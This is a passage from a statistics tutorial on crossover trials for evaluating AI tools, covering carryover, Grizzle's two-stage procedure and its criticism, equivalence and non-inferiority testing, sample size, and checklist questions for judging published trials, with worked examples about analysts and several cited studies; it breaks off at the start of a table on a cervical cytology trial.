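In 2015, Vegas and two colleagues published detailed guidelines on these analyses for software engineering researchers, recommending mixed models. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) checked whether the guidelines had worked by examining 67 experiments from 48 publications that had cited them up to March 2024. The median experiment had 21 participants, and most participants were students.

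Reviewers recorded how the analyses of 67 experiments dealt with four problems: practice or fatigue, the order of the treatments, differences between people, and carryover. Counting each problem in each experiment as one case, researchers included the relevant term in their model in 23.8% of cases, and neither dealt with the problem nor mentioned it in 47.0%. Practice and fatigue went unmentioned in 26 experiments. None of the analyses modelled all four problems, and 29 experiments relied on simple significance tests.

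Requiring an AB/BA trial to model all four is too strict, because its data cannot separate carryover from a treatment effect that changes between periods. Frattini and colleagues accept an analysis that acknowledged carryover without modelling it. But every experiment in their sample cited the guidelines, so they expect practice in the rest of the field to be worse.

The review ends before most trials of current AI tools, so it is now a historical baseline. There seems to be no newer count for software engineering. Liu and Zhang reviewed 33 newer papers with within-subject designs, but these covered experiments on survey respondents, and their aim was to collect figures for an analysis of carryover. Ishikane and colleagues' model for the mpox trial still omitted the period term, although adding it takes only one more word in the formula.

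## Carryover: what the data can and cannot show

The analysts' times gave the right answer, a saving of 10 minutes, because both conditions taught the analysts equally. Suppose instead that seeing the tool's output gives people habits that make them 6 minutes faster by hand afterwards. The second batch in sequence BA then takes 46 minutes instead of 52:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 1 minus period 2 |
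|---|---|---|---|
| AB (12 analysts) | 60 by hand | 42 with the tool | 18 |
| BA (12 analysts) | 50 with the tool | 46 by hand | 4 |

The same formulas now give a saving of (18 − 4)/2 = 7 minutes and a second-period gain of (18 + 4)/2 = 11 minutes. This understates the tool's saving by 3 minutes and overstates the gain from practice by the same amount.

As in the earlier examples, the error is half of how much more people keep from the tool than from working by hand.

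### Why carryover is hard to detect

Each analyst does one batch by hand and one with the tool, so without carryover the two sequences should take the same total time on average. In the original example, both totals were 102 minutes. Now the total is 102 minutes in sequence AB and 96 in BA, so the estimated carryover is the difference, 6 minutes.

Unfortunately, it is a very imprecise one. Subtracting an analyst's two times removes that person's usual speed, but adding them counts it twice. If times vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the correlation between a person's two times is 0.82, the differences have the standard deviation of 12 minutes used before. The difference between the sequence totals then has a standard error of

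20 × √(2(1 + 0.82)) × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 15.6 minutes

The standard error of the saving is only 2.45 minutes, but the 95% interval for the carryover runs from −26 to 38 minutes, which includes everything from a serious loss of skill to a benefit larger than the tool's own. A test at the 10% level would detect a true carryover of 6 minutes about 12% of the time, compared with a 10% rate of false positives when there is no carryover. The employer would need about 1,000 analysts for an 80% chance of detecting it. The high correlation that makes the crossover's estimate of the saving precise also leaves it with very little power to detect carryover.

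### Three explanations for the same averages

Even with 1,000 analysts, a difference in the totals would not have to come from carryover. Each of these explanations produces exactly the four averages above:

| Explanation | Saving from the tool | Gain from practice | What else is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | Using the tool first makes people 6 minutes faster by hand |
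| Different groups | 7 minutes | 11 minutes | The BA analysts are 3 minutes faster at every batch |
| A changing effect | 10 minutes in period 1, 4 in period 2 | 14 minutes | Nothing |

Statisticians call these effects aliased. As Koner explains, four averages contain only three independent differences. The condition and the period account for two, leaving one for everything else. The estimate of 7 minutes is wrong in the first row but right in the other two, where it is the average saving over both periods. So even a clear difference between the totals does not prove the estimate is biased.

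Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups, but they can still differ by chance. This is why the security-warning study by Johnson and colleagues, in which the order of the tools seemed to matter more than the tools themselves, was so hard to interpret. Jiang and Ding prove that without an assumption about carryover, an AB/BA trial allows an unbiased estimate of the effect in period 1, but not of the effect in period 2 or of the carryover.

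### The two-stage procedure

In 1965, the statistician Grizzle proposed using a test for carryover to choose the analysis. The researcher compares the sequence totals, using the 10% level because the test has low power. If the result is not significant, the researcher analyses both periods as usual. If it is significant, the researcher discards period 2 and compares the groups in period 1, before carryover could occur.

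The procedure became standard. When the statistician Stephen Senn joined a drug company in 1987, its programmers had already written software that ran all the steps and returned a P value. Two years later, in *The performance of the two-stage analysis of two-treatment, two-period crossover trials*, Freeman showed that the procedure produces too many false positives even when there is no carryover, and far more when there is some. Larger samples make this worse, because smaller amounts of carryover are then enough to raise the false positive rate. Freeman concluded that the procedure was "too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

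Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, gives figures for a trial the size of the analysts'. Senn simulated 1,000 trials with 12 people in each sequence, a correlation of 0.7, no treatment effect and no carryover:

| Analysis | Significant results in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Both periods, always | 50 |
| Period 1 only, always | 53 |
| Two-stage procedure | 91 |

A test at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives for a treatment effect. The two-stage procedure gave nearly twice as many. Just over half of these, 48, came from the period 1 comparison in the 99 trials where the carryover test was significant.

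Chance differences between the groups cause both errors. If the slower analysts happen to land in sequence AB, their total time is longer, which looks like carryover. They are also slower in period 1, when they work by hand, so the tool looks better than it is. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) gives the correlation between the period 1 estimate and the carryover estimate as √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between a person's two results. This correlation between the estimates is 0.92 in Senn's simulation and 0.95 for the analysts. Senn therefore regards the carryover test mainly as a way of finding unlucky randomisations. Comparing each person with themselves protects against such randomisations, but the procedure drops that comparison when it is most needed.

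The correction is also much larger than the bias. The period 1 estimate always equals the crossover estimate plus half the difference between the sequence totals. For the analysts, that difference must reach about 27 minutes to be significant, so switching to period 1 after a significant result changes the estimated saving by at least 13 minutes, when the actual bias is 3 minutes.

Researchers still use the procedure, as Senn (2022) complained in *Viewpoint* more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. Even in trials with four periods, using the sequences ABAB and BABA, the same kind of pretest produces confidence intervals that miss the true effect far too often.

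### Senn's advice and the replies

Senn's rule is never to use the two-stage procedure, and to base the case for a crossover on biology and pharmacology instead of on a test for carryover. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he compares testing for carryover to screening for a disease, which no statistician would recommend without asking how often the screening is wrong. He concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence against carryover.

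Koner describes a correction that Senn proposed for researchers who insist on testing in two stages. They multiply the two significance levels, so after a carryover test at 10%, the period 1 test has to be significant at 0.5% instead of 5%. This controls false positives, but in the analysts' trial, a period 1 test at that level would have only about a 5% chance of detecting a true saving of 10 minutes.

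Freeman had recommended a Bayesian analysis by Grieve, which combines the data with a prior belief about carryover. Replying to Senn's 2020 article, Grieve conceded that this analysis has a major flaw because it treats carryover and the treatment effect as unrelated, although carryover is very unlikely to be larger than the effect. In their joint 1998 paper, Senn had predicted that an analysis without this flaw would support the ordinary crossover estimate in most trials, but Grieve had still not managed to produce one. The statistician Christian Hennig replied that testing assumptions first can work in other settings if researchers choose the tests well.

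Analysing both periods is often better than using period 1 alone, even when there is carryover. Willan (1988), in *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial*, cites a result that the crossover analysis has more power than period 1 alone if the carryover is less than 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)) times the treatment effect. For the analysts, the limit is 1.4 times the effect, or 14 minutes for a tool that saves 10. With a carryover of 6 minutes, the crossover analysis has about a 78% chance of detecting the saving, down from 97% without carryover. Period 1 alone has about a 22% chance. The typical error of the crossover estimate, including the bias, is 3.9 minutes, compared with 8.2 for period 1 alone.

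Part of this argument is less convincing for AI tools than for drugs, because a tool that saves no time can still have carryover. Several statisticians assume that a treatment with no effect leaves no carryover, which would mean that carryover cannot make a useless treatment look effective or harmful. But suppose checking the tool's drafts takes exactly as long as finding the figures by hand. Analysts could still learn from the drafts where the figures usually are. If that makes them 6 minutes faster by hand afterwards, the tool will appear to slow them down by 3 minutes in the trial.

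### Behavioural carryover

Shi and Ye (2024), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, use the term behavioural carryover for the lasting influence of a treatment that has changed how a person behaves. A washout may not remove it. Their example is REACH, a trial in which 247 young women and girls used a vaginal ring and a daily pill to prevent HIV, for six months each. Someone used to replacing a ring once a month might find a daily pill especially burdensome. A washout would also have been unethical because it would have left participants without protection.

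A crossover trial can miss a real effect if people keep some of a tool's benefits after they stop using it, and it can show a false effect if using the tool has made them worse at working without it. For example, if an AI tool saves no time but leaves analysts 6 minutes slower without it, their trial would show a statistically significant saving about 22% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. Skill loss is therefore the greater risk for an employer who wants proof that a tool works.

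In REACH, the share of participants who used the product consistently was 7.6 percentage points higher with the ring in period 1 and 8.4 points higher in period 2. Shi and Ye are too confident in concluding from this similarity that any carryover is unlikely to have changed the result much. The 0.8-point gap between the periods is another form of the difference in sequence totals, and a rough calculation puts its 95% interval at 17 points or more on either side. Carryover could therefore bias the estimate by half that amount, which is about as large as the estimated benefit of the ring.

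### Designs that can estimate carryover

To separate carryover from the other explanations, some people have to stay in the same condition. Balaam's design, from 1968, adds the sequences AA and BB to AB and BA, and is the two-batch version of the stepped double wedge. If the analysts' new habits help only when they work by hand, the averages would be:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
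| AA | 60 by hand | 52 by hand |
| AB | 60 by hand | 42 with the tool |
| BA | 50 with the tool | 46 by hand |
| BB | 50 with the tool | 42 with the tool |

In period 2, the analysts in AA and BA work by hand and differ only in what they did in period 1, so the 6-minute gap between them is the carryover. Comparing BB with AB in the same way shows no carryover when analysts have the tool. Jiang and Ding confirm that this design gives unbiased estimates of the effect in each period and of the carryover, without assuming that either is zero.

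The drawback is that the estimates are imprecise. With six analysts in each sequence, the estimate of 6 minutes has a standard error of 11.5. The employer would need about 550 analysts for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 1,000 in an AB/BA trial. The tool's effect also becomes less certain. Analysts in AB speed up by 18 minutes and those in AA by 8, so the tool saves new users an estimated 10 minutes, but the standard error is 6.9 instead of 2.45.

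More periods let researchers estimate carryover within each person. Koner gives the example of a trial with the sequences ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA, in which each condition follows itself as often as it follows the other. How much this costs depends on what researchers are willing to assume. In a comment on Senn (2012), in *The nuisance parameter nuisance*, Senn compares four models for a trial with the sequences AABB and BBAA:

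| Assumption about carryover | Relative variance of the treatment effect |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Depends only on the previous treatment | 1.1 |
| Occurs only after a change of treatment | 1.5 |
| Could take any form | 6 |

The last model needs six times as many people as the first for the same precision. The models that need fewer people fit AI tools poorly, because habits learned from the tool may help people who then work by hand more than people who still have it, and people who keep using the tool may keep learning from it.

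No statistical method avoids the choice either. Kabaila and Giri constructed a 95% interval for AB/BA trials that is valid whatever the carryover but gets shorter when there seems to be none. In their example, with a correlation of 0.5, it is on average about 8% shorter than the period 1 interval if there is no carryover, and at worst about 6% longer. The ordinary crossover interval is half as long as the period 1 interval, but only because it assumes no carryover.

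### What to report

Senn concludes in *The AB/BA crossover* that any rational analysis of this design depends on assumptions about carryover. Researchers should therefore state their assumptions before the trial and defend them from the design. In the analysts' case, researchers would write down what the analysts could learn from the tool and still use by hand, which of it the training already covers, and how many minutes the rest might save. Citing a one-week washout is a weak argument if the likely carryover is a habit.

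They can then show what other assumptions would do to the result. The correction is simple, since the true saving equals the estimate plus half the carryover:

| Assumed effect of the tool on later work by hand | Saving from the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes slower | 4 minutes | −1.1 to 9.1 |
| None | 7 minutes | 1.9 to 12.1 |
| 6 minutes faster | 10 minutes | 4.9 to 15.1 |

The evidence that the tool saves time holds up unless using the tool makes analysts about 4 minutes slower when they later work by hand. Employers can judge whether such a slowdown is plausible much more easily than they can interpret a P value for carryover.

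Analysing period 1 alone is a useful sensitivity check if researchers report it regardless of the other results. For the analysts, it gives a saving of 10 minutes (interval −7 to 27). Senn's 2012 article describes a real trial that compared two asthma drugs in 13 children. The difference between the drugs in how fast the children could breathe out was 47 litres per minute using both periods (95% interval 22 to 70) and 54 using period 1 alone (−46 to 154). The similar estimates are mildly reassuring, but the period 1 interval is too wide to contradict the result from both periods.

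Researchers should report the estimated carryover with its interval, here 6 minutes (−26 to 38), rather than describe it as absent or present. Timing one batch done by hand before the trial makes both checks more informative. If that time also has a correlation of 0.82 with the time for each later batch, adjusting for it cuts the standard error of the carryover from 15.6 minutes to 8.0 and that of the period 1 saving from 8.2 to 4.7. Senn warns that baseline measurements do not eliminate the problem of carryover, and the carryover interval would still extend about 17 minutes either side of the estimate.

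### Two recent papers

In *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students* (Yaowalaorng, Lokeskrawee and colleagues, 2026), 60 students used three sets of rules, a week apart, to decide how urgently patients needed care. The researchers report "no measurable carryover" and take this as a sign that a week between periods was enough. They are more careful about accuracy, saying that they found no significant difference between the systems but could not establish equivalence. Similarly, the failure to detect carryover does not establish that there was none.

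Their results by period are more informative than the test. In period 1, when carryover was impossible, students needed 37.9 minutes with the system called TRIAGE and 27.8 with the one called MOPH. The gap was similar in the later periods, so the conclusion that TRIAGE is slower doesn't depend on assuming there was no carryover. The share of cases that students classified correctly, however, was 5.2 percentage points higher with TRIAGE than with MOPH in period 1 but 5.6 points lower in period 3. The overall difference of 1.2 points doesn't show this reversal. The researchers found that the differences in accuracy between systems changed over time, and fatigue, carryover or differences between the groups could have contributed.

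In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), sixteen developers supervised several AI coding agents at once, with and without a tool for planning and monitoring the agents' work. Their survey scores did not differ significantly between the first and second sessions, but the researchers rightly caution that a sample this small does not rule out learning or carryover. An interval would have made this clearer. On a seven-point scale, the reported figures for the effort of supervising agents are compatible with scores from about 1.4 points lower to 0.8 points higher in the second session.

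Comparing sessions is also a poor test for carryover because it mixes carryover with practice. The same problem affects the analysts' second-period gain, which rose from 8 minutes to 11. The design is a better reason to suspect carryover. Before using the tool, developers watched a video that taught them to plan tasks and keep the agents' work separate. Half of them then worked without the tool later in the same 80-minute visit and could have used the same methods. If they did, the 63% increase in completed tasks per minute that Long and colleagues found probably understates the combined effect of the tool and its training.

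## Testing equivalence and choosing the sample size

Failing to find a difference in the quality of work does little to show that an AI tool leaves quality unchanged, just as failing to find carryover does little to rule it out. An equivalence test instead requires evidence against any difference large enough to matter.

Suppose the 24 analysts also write a short summary of each batch, and an assessor scores it out of 100 against a list of points it should contain. The employer has decided that a difference of less than 5 points in either direction doesn't matter. On average, summaries score 1 point lower with the tool.

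### The two one-sided tests

The standard method is a pair of ordinary t-tests. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined it for drug trials with a balanced crossover design while working at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the analysts, the steps are:

1. Calculate the standard error of the difference, as for time. If the differences between an analyst's two scores have a standard deviation of 8 within each sequence, the standard error is 8/√24 = 1.63 points.
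2. Test for an unacceptable loss. The estimate of −1 lies 4 points above the lower margin of −5, and 4/1.63 = 2.45 standard errors.
3. Test for an equally large gain. The estimate lies 6 points below the upper margin of 5, and 6/1.63 = 3.67 standard errors.
4. Compare both results with 1.72, the value a t-statistic with 22 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time by chance. Both are larger, so the researcher can claim equivalence.

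The P values are 0.011 for the loss and 0.0007 for the gain. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports only the larger value, because if that is significant, so is the smaller one.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer as the two tests. The test for a loss succeeds when the estimate minus 1.72 standard errors is above −5, and the test for a gain succeeds when the estimate plus 1.72 standard errors is below 5. Those two values are the ends of the 90% interval, which leaves out 5% on each side. Here the interval runs from −3.8 to 1.8, which is inside the margins. The risk of falsely claiming equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%, because the true difference cannot be both below −5 and above 5. The 95% interval that EMA prefers, from −4.4 to 2.4, is also inside the margins.

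With a margin of 3 points, the same data do not show equivalence. The estimate is 2 points, or 1.22 standard errors, above the lower margin of −3, and the 90% interval extends below that margin.

Lakens points out that an equivalence test and an ordinary significance test together have four possible outcomes. With a standard deviation of 8 and a margin of 5, the analysts' trial could produce any of them:

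| Analysts | Average difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −1 | −3.8 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 6 | −1 | −8.0 to 6.0 | No | No |
| 400 | −1 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | −6 | −8.8 to −3.2 | Yes | No |

With six analysts, the trial could not have shown equivalence even if the two averages had been identical. Schuirmann explains that equivalence cannot be shown whenever the standard error is larger than the margin divided by the critical t-value. For six analysts that limit is 5/2.13 = 2.3 points, and their standard error is 3.3. The P value of 0.77 for a difference is therefore not strong evidence that quality is the same, although many people would read it that way.

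Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives a similar example in which researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes does not affect people's mood. Mood ratings differ by 0.32 points between the groups, and the equivalence margin is 0.5. With 15 people in each group, the result is inconclusive, even though the observed difference is smaller than the margin. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the difference is both statistically significant and small enough to count as equivalent.

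### Why adequate power is not enough

Drug researchers used to rely on what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They tested for a difference and, if the result was not significant, checked whether the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. If it did, they concluded that the drugs were equivalent. Anyone with a non-significant result from a fairly large trial may still be tempted to reason this way.

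Schuirmann shows that the power approach can favour less precise trials. Suppose a small trial has a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the trial passes as equivalent under the power approach. If the standard error is 2, the difference is significant and the trial fails, although it gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. With the two one-sided tests, only the more precise trial shows equivalence.

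The power approach also has no fixed error rate. When the true difference equals the margin, the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence can reach 6.0% in a crossover with 12 people and 9.6% in one with 42. In very large trials it can approach 20%.

### How many people the trial needs

If N people take part, half in each sequence, the standard error is SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of the period differences. In a large trial, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it fits inside the margins only if the estimate is inside both margins by more than 1.645 standard errors.

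Suppose the true difference is zero and the researcher wants 80% power. The estimate may then stray too far in 20% of trials, which means 10% in each direction. A normally distributed estimate lands more than 1.282 standard errors above its true value 10% of the time, so the margin has to equal 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors. Solving for N gives

N = SD² × (z for α + z for β/2)² ÷ margin²

Here α is the significance level of each test, 5%, and β is the acceptable chance of missing true equivalence, 20%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. For a margin of 5 points, N = 64 × 8.56/25 = 21.9, or 22 people. For a margin of 3 points, N = 60.9, which rounds up to 62 so that each sequence has equal numbers.

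The formula uses the normal distribution, which slightly overstates power in small trials because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation. With 22 analysts, the actual power is about 76%, and the trial needs 24 to reach 80%. At 62 analysts, the correction is negligible.

The assumption that the true difference is zero matters much more. The FDA's general guidance on trial statistics warns that a sample size based on it will be too small if the conditions really differ. For a margin of 5 points and a standard deviation of 8, approximate calculations give:

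| True loss of quality | Power with 24 analysts | Analysts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 81% | 24 |
| 1 point | 74% | 28 |
| 2 points | 55% | 46 |
| 3 points | 32% | about 100 |

An employer who expects a small loss of quality in return for the time saved should assume that loss when calculating the sample size. Otherwise, the trial will probably be too small to show equivalence, even when the loss is acceptable.

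Scoring more work from each analyst also reduces the number of analysts needed, but only to a limit. Suppose that 40 of the variance of 64 comes from differences between individual pieces of work, and the other 24 comes from analysts responding differently to the tool or having good and bad days. Scoring twice as many pieces per person cuts the 40 to 20, and a margin of 3 points then requires 42 analysts instead of 62. Even with unlimited work from each person, the trial would need about 24 analysts.

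The standard deviation is usually the weakest part of the calculation. If a pilot with 12 analysts gives a standard deviation of 8, its 95% interval runs from about 5.6 to 14.0. With a margin of 5 points, the trial might need anything from 12 to 68 people. Planning for a value above the pilot's estimate is safer than adjusting the sample size halfway through. The EMA warns that such adjustments can substantially raise the risk of falsely claiming equivalence, even if the person making them doesn't know who was in which condition.

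Researchers with a fixed number of participants may want to choose the equivalence margin based on their sample size. Lakens suggests that when there is no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, they use the smallest difference they have enough power to examine. This is a poor rule for deciding whether to use an AI tool, because the smallest trials get the widest margins. With six analysts, the margin would be 10 points or more.

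### Margins for times

For task times, a margin in percent often makes more sense than one in minutes. The researcher analyses the logarithms of the times, applies the two one-sided tests, and converts the interval back into a ratio. Suppose an employer wants to replace an expensive AI tool with a cheaper one if the work takes equally long. If the log times average 0.03 lower with the cheaper tool and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error for 24 analysts is 0.061. The 90% interval runs from −0.135 to 0.075 on the log scale, which converts to between 87% and 108% of the time taken with the expensive tool.

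Whether a result counts as equivalent depends on the limits. Drug regulators usually require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of two products' blood levels to lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric for ratios because 1/0.80 = 1.25, so swapping the two products in the ratio turns 80% into 125%.

*Confidence Interval*, a post on a bioequivalence forum, traces the 20% to someone asking a department of clinical pharmacology what difference would be acceptable. At that time researchers compared plain averages, so the limits were 80% and 120%. In a survey at a 1989 conference in Toronto, about a third of participants wanted to keep that range and never use logarithms. Another third wanted to use them always, with limits of 80% and 125%, and the rest wanted to let the data decide. The story of the question is an anecdote, but it fits FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing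 Bioequivalence* (2022), which says the limits generally rest on a clinical judgment that products outside them should not reach the market.

Nobody judged differences within the limits of 80% and 125% to be unimportant for office work. If a batch takes 60 minutes by hand, those limits allow anything from 48 to 75 minutes. A tool that cuts the time to 50 minutes would count as equivalent to no tool, although the employer might pay for it. The limits are even less suitable for accuracy. Analysts who get 97% of figures right by hand could fall to 78% with the tool and still be within the limits, but their errors would rise from 6 to about 45 in a batch of 200.

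Narrower limits require more people. With a standard deviation of 0.30 on the log scale, the formula gives 16 analysts for limits of 80% and 125%, but 70 for limits of 90% and 111%.

The drug rule also compares only averages. The FDA's 2001 *Guidance for Industry* notes that the usual method does not assess how much the difference between two products varies from person to person. If a tool raises half the analysts' scores by 8 points and lowers the other half's by 8, the average difference is zero, and a large enough trial will show equivalence. Giving everyone the tool would still make half the staff perform noticeably worse, and only a design that repeats each condition could reveal this.

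### How flaws create false equivalence

Flaws that make the two conditions look more alike favour a claim of equivalence, but flaws that only add noise make equivalence harder to show. For example, if an assessor scores erratically, the standard deviation rises and the confidence interval widens.

Suppose the tool really lowers the quality of the summaries by 6 points, which is more than the margin of 5. Each of these flaws would bring the apparent loss below the margin:

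| Flaw | Apparent loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points |
| Analysts secretly use the tool for a quarter of their human-only work | 4.5 points |
| Half the tasks are so easy that everyone gets full marks | 3.0 points |
| A fifth of the reference answers are wrong, so nobody scores on them | 4.8 points |
| A fifth of the work in each condition is missing, and the researcher fills in the overall average | 4.8 points |

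A coarse scale can hide the loss completely. If the assessor marks summaries only as acceptable or not, and anything above 60 is acceptable, a fall from 88 to 82 may not change any result.

Recruiting more people does not fix any of these problems. If a tool's true loss is 6 points but its apparent loss is 3, a trial with 62 analysts and a standard deviation of 8 gives a 90% interval from −4.7 to −1.3, and the researcher would claim equivalence.

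*Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) compared AI systems working alone with nine physicians on 25 multiple-choice questions about aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. It was not a crossover trial, but its equivalence test, which used a margin of 10 percentage points, had several of these weaknesses. The AI systems answered 94.0% of the questions correctly and the physicians 92.4%, with a 90% interval for the difference from −3.2 to 6.4 points. Ekingen and Ucdal concluded that the two were equivalent.

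Most answers were correct, which made it hard to distinguish good physicians from better ones. Both AI systems got all eight diagnosis questions right, so the researchers could not tell whether the ability to read images had helped. The 10-point margin was also generous, because the physicians got only 7.6% of answers wrong and a loss of 10 points would more than double that error rate.

Ekingen and Ucdal's claim that one AI system matched the radiologists is even weaker. Both scored 92.0%, and the reported interval for the difference runs from −8.4 to 8.4 points. A standard calculation from the AI's 23 correct answers out of 25 and the radiologists' 69 out of 75 gives −10.3 to 10.3, just outside the equivalence margin, even when it treats the radiologists' 75 answers as independent. They were not independent, because three people answered the same 25 questions. Ekingen and Ucdal call for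 at least 100 to 200 questions for a definitive conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the tests as "rigorous statistical evidence".

### Safeguards

Before the trial, the researcher should check that the tasks can separate good work from poor work. For example, experienced analysts and trainees could summarise the same reports. If the experienced analysts score 10 points higher, the tasks and scoring can detect a difference of the size that matters. If both groups score 95, the researcher needs harder reports or a finer scale.

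The check can also be part of the trial. EMA considers a third group on a placebo the most direct way to show that a drug trial can detect a difference. The equivalent for the analysts would be a third condition that is known to be worse, such as working by hand in half the time. If scores in that condition are no lower, similar scores with and without the tool are very little evidence that the two are equivalent. But adding this condition means every analyst has to do a third batch.

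When a trial has no third condition, the EMA expects researchers to compare the standard treatment's results with those from earlier trials, including how much they vary and how often participants broke the trial rules. An employer can compare the human-only work with records of ordinary work. If analysts usually make six errors in a batch but only one in the trial's human-only work, the reports may be too easy, or someone may be using AI.

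Seeded errors test whether people are still paying attention. For example, the researcher could alter ten reports so that a total does not match the figures above it, and count how many the analysts notice in each condition. If they notice nine out of ten by hand but six out of ten with the tool, they are checking less carefully with the tool, even if their overall scores are similar. The errors should be in the reports, not in the tool's drafts, so that analysts see them in both conditions. Errors planted in the drafts can show how often people accept the tool's mistakes, but they also make the tool worse than it is, so the researcher should leave those drafts out of the main quality score.

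The researcher should also analyse the data in two ways: an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes all work as randomised, and a per-protocol analysis, which includes only work that followed the rules. If people secretly use the tool when they aren't allowed to, the intention-to-treat analysis will understate the difference. The per-protocol analysis may leave out the hardest reports, which can bias it in either direction.

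EMA advises against automatically excluding people who broke the rules, but it also says researchers should not simply ignore a switch to the other treatment, as an as-randomised analysis does. In the trial of analysts, a reasonable compromise is to keep everyone in the analysis and correct both ends of the interval for secret use. If analysts used the tool for a quarter of their human-only work, the researcher divides both ends by 0.75. The interval from −3.8 to 1.8 becomes −5.1 to 2.4, and the trial no longer shows equivalence within 5 points.

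The researcher should claim equivalence only if the as-randomised, as-followed and corrected results all support it. Agreement between them makes it less likely that rule-breaking explains the finding, but easy tasks or bad reference answers would distort all three in the same way.

The EMA also allows researchers to choose a more uniform group of participants to make differences easier to detect, provided that the treatment works the same way in that group. This condition is hard to meet with AI tools. Limiting a trial to experienced analysts would reduce random variation, but those analysts may also catch mistakes by the tool that new analysts would miss.

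### Claiming that work is faster and no worse

The analysts' tool has to pass a superiority test for time and a non-inferiority test for quality. If the analysts learn equally from both conditions, it passes the superiority test, with an estimated saving of 10 minutes (95% interval 4.9 to 15.1). The 95% interval for quality runs from −4.4 to 2.4 points, so the tool passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. With a margin of 3 it would fail, and the employer could claim only that the work is faster.

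The sample size has to be large enough for the harder of the two tests. For non-inferiority at the 2.5% level, the formula becomes

N = SD² × (1.96 + z for β)² ÷ (margin − expected loss)²

If the trial has a 90% chance of passing each test, it has at least an 80% chance of passing both. The trial needs about 16 analysts to detect a saving of 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 12. It needs about 28 to show non-inferiority on quality with a margin of 5 points if the employer expects no loss, and about 44 if the employer expects a loss of 1 point. A trial planned only around time would therefore be too small to support the claim about quality.

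The claim should match the tests, so it should read "faster, with a loss of less than 5 points" rather than "faster and just as good". According to the FDA's guidance on non-inferiority, a successful trial of this kind will rarely justify calling a new drug "equivalent" or "similar" to the old one.

If quality is higher with the tool, the researcher may want to claim superiority on quality too. In drug trials, the FDA accepts this claim without a stricter significance level once the drug has passed the non-inferiority test. The EMA wants researchers to plan the extra claim in advance. It also wants them to include the claim in their correction for multiple tests, because other outcomes may depend on the same error rate.

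### Several measures of quality

Quality often has several measures, such as wrong figures, missing figures and unclear summaries. If the tool has to pass on every measure, each added measure makes it more likely that a good tool will fail. A tool with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent measures has a 59% chance of passing them all.

If passing on any one of five measures is enough for a claim, the risk of a false claim rises. With a 2.5% error rate per test, a tool that is unacceptable on all five would pass at least one about 12% of the time. Dividing the error rate by five, so that each test uses 0.5%, keeps the overall risk below 2.5%. Alternatively, the researcher can rank the measures by importance in advance, test them in that order, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then keep the 2.5% error rate, but a failure near the top of the list rules out any claim about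 the measures below it.

A trial of breast cancer screening shows why the measures should stay separate. Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two ways of reading mammograms to the same 31,301 women. In the standard process, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, nobody read the mammograms that AI classified as low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second process reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it also increased the number of women recalled for further tests by 14.8% (95% interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and the researchers could not show non-inferiority on that outcome.

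The AI process failed under a rule that requires success on every measure. A combined score might have hidden the extra recalls by offsetting them with the extra cancers found. With separate results, a screening service can decide whether finding one more cancer per 1,000 women is worth the additional recalls. It can also consider the type of scan, since detection and recall rates both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

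## Judging a published crossover trial

An employer who reads that an AI tool is faster and no less accurate than unaided staff usually has to judge someone else's trial. Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. What did the researchers randomise? It may be people, cases or single tasks. If everyone worked in the same order, the trial has no protection against practice effects.
2. Did they cross the order of conditions with the task sets? Chomutare and colleagues gave every coder the long notes first, so they could not separate the effect of length from the effect of practice.
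3. What was the washout meant to clear? A gap can clear tiredness and the memory of particular cases, but not a technique that people learned from the tool.
4. Did the analysis allow for period, and for differences between people?
5. Who dropped out, and from which sequence?
6. What margin did the researchers fix, and when? Ishikane and colleagues had none for accuracy, so their perfect scores could not support a claim about quality.
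7. Which version of the tool did people use, and what else changed along with it?

Whether a flaw invalidates a trial depends on which way it biases the result and whether that bias could plausibly be as large as the reported effect.

### A trial with 1,920 cervical slides

Xue and colleagues tested a deep learning system that helps staff find abnormal cells in cervical screening samples. Four cytopathologists, who diagnose disease from cells and had only one to three years' experience, read slides from 1,920 women with the system and with an ordinary microscope. According to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), the women came from four Chinese centres, and three senior cytopathologists supplied the reference standard, with two reading the slides and the third settling disagreements.

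| Outcome | Microscope | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
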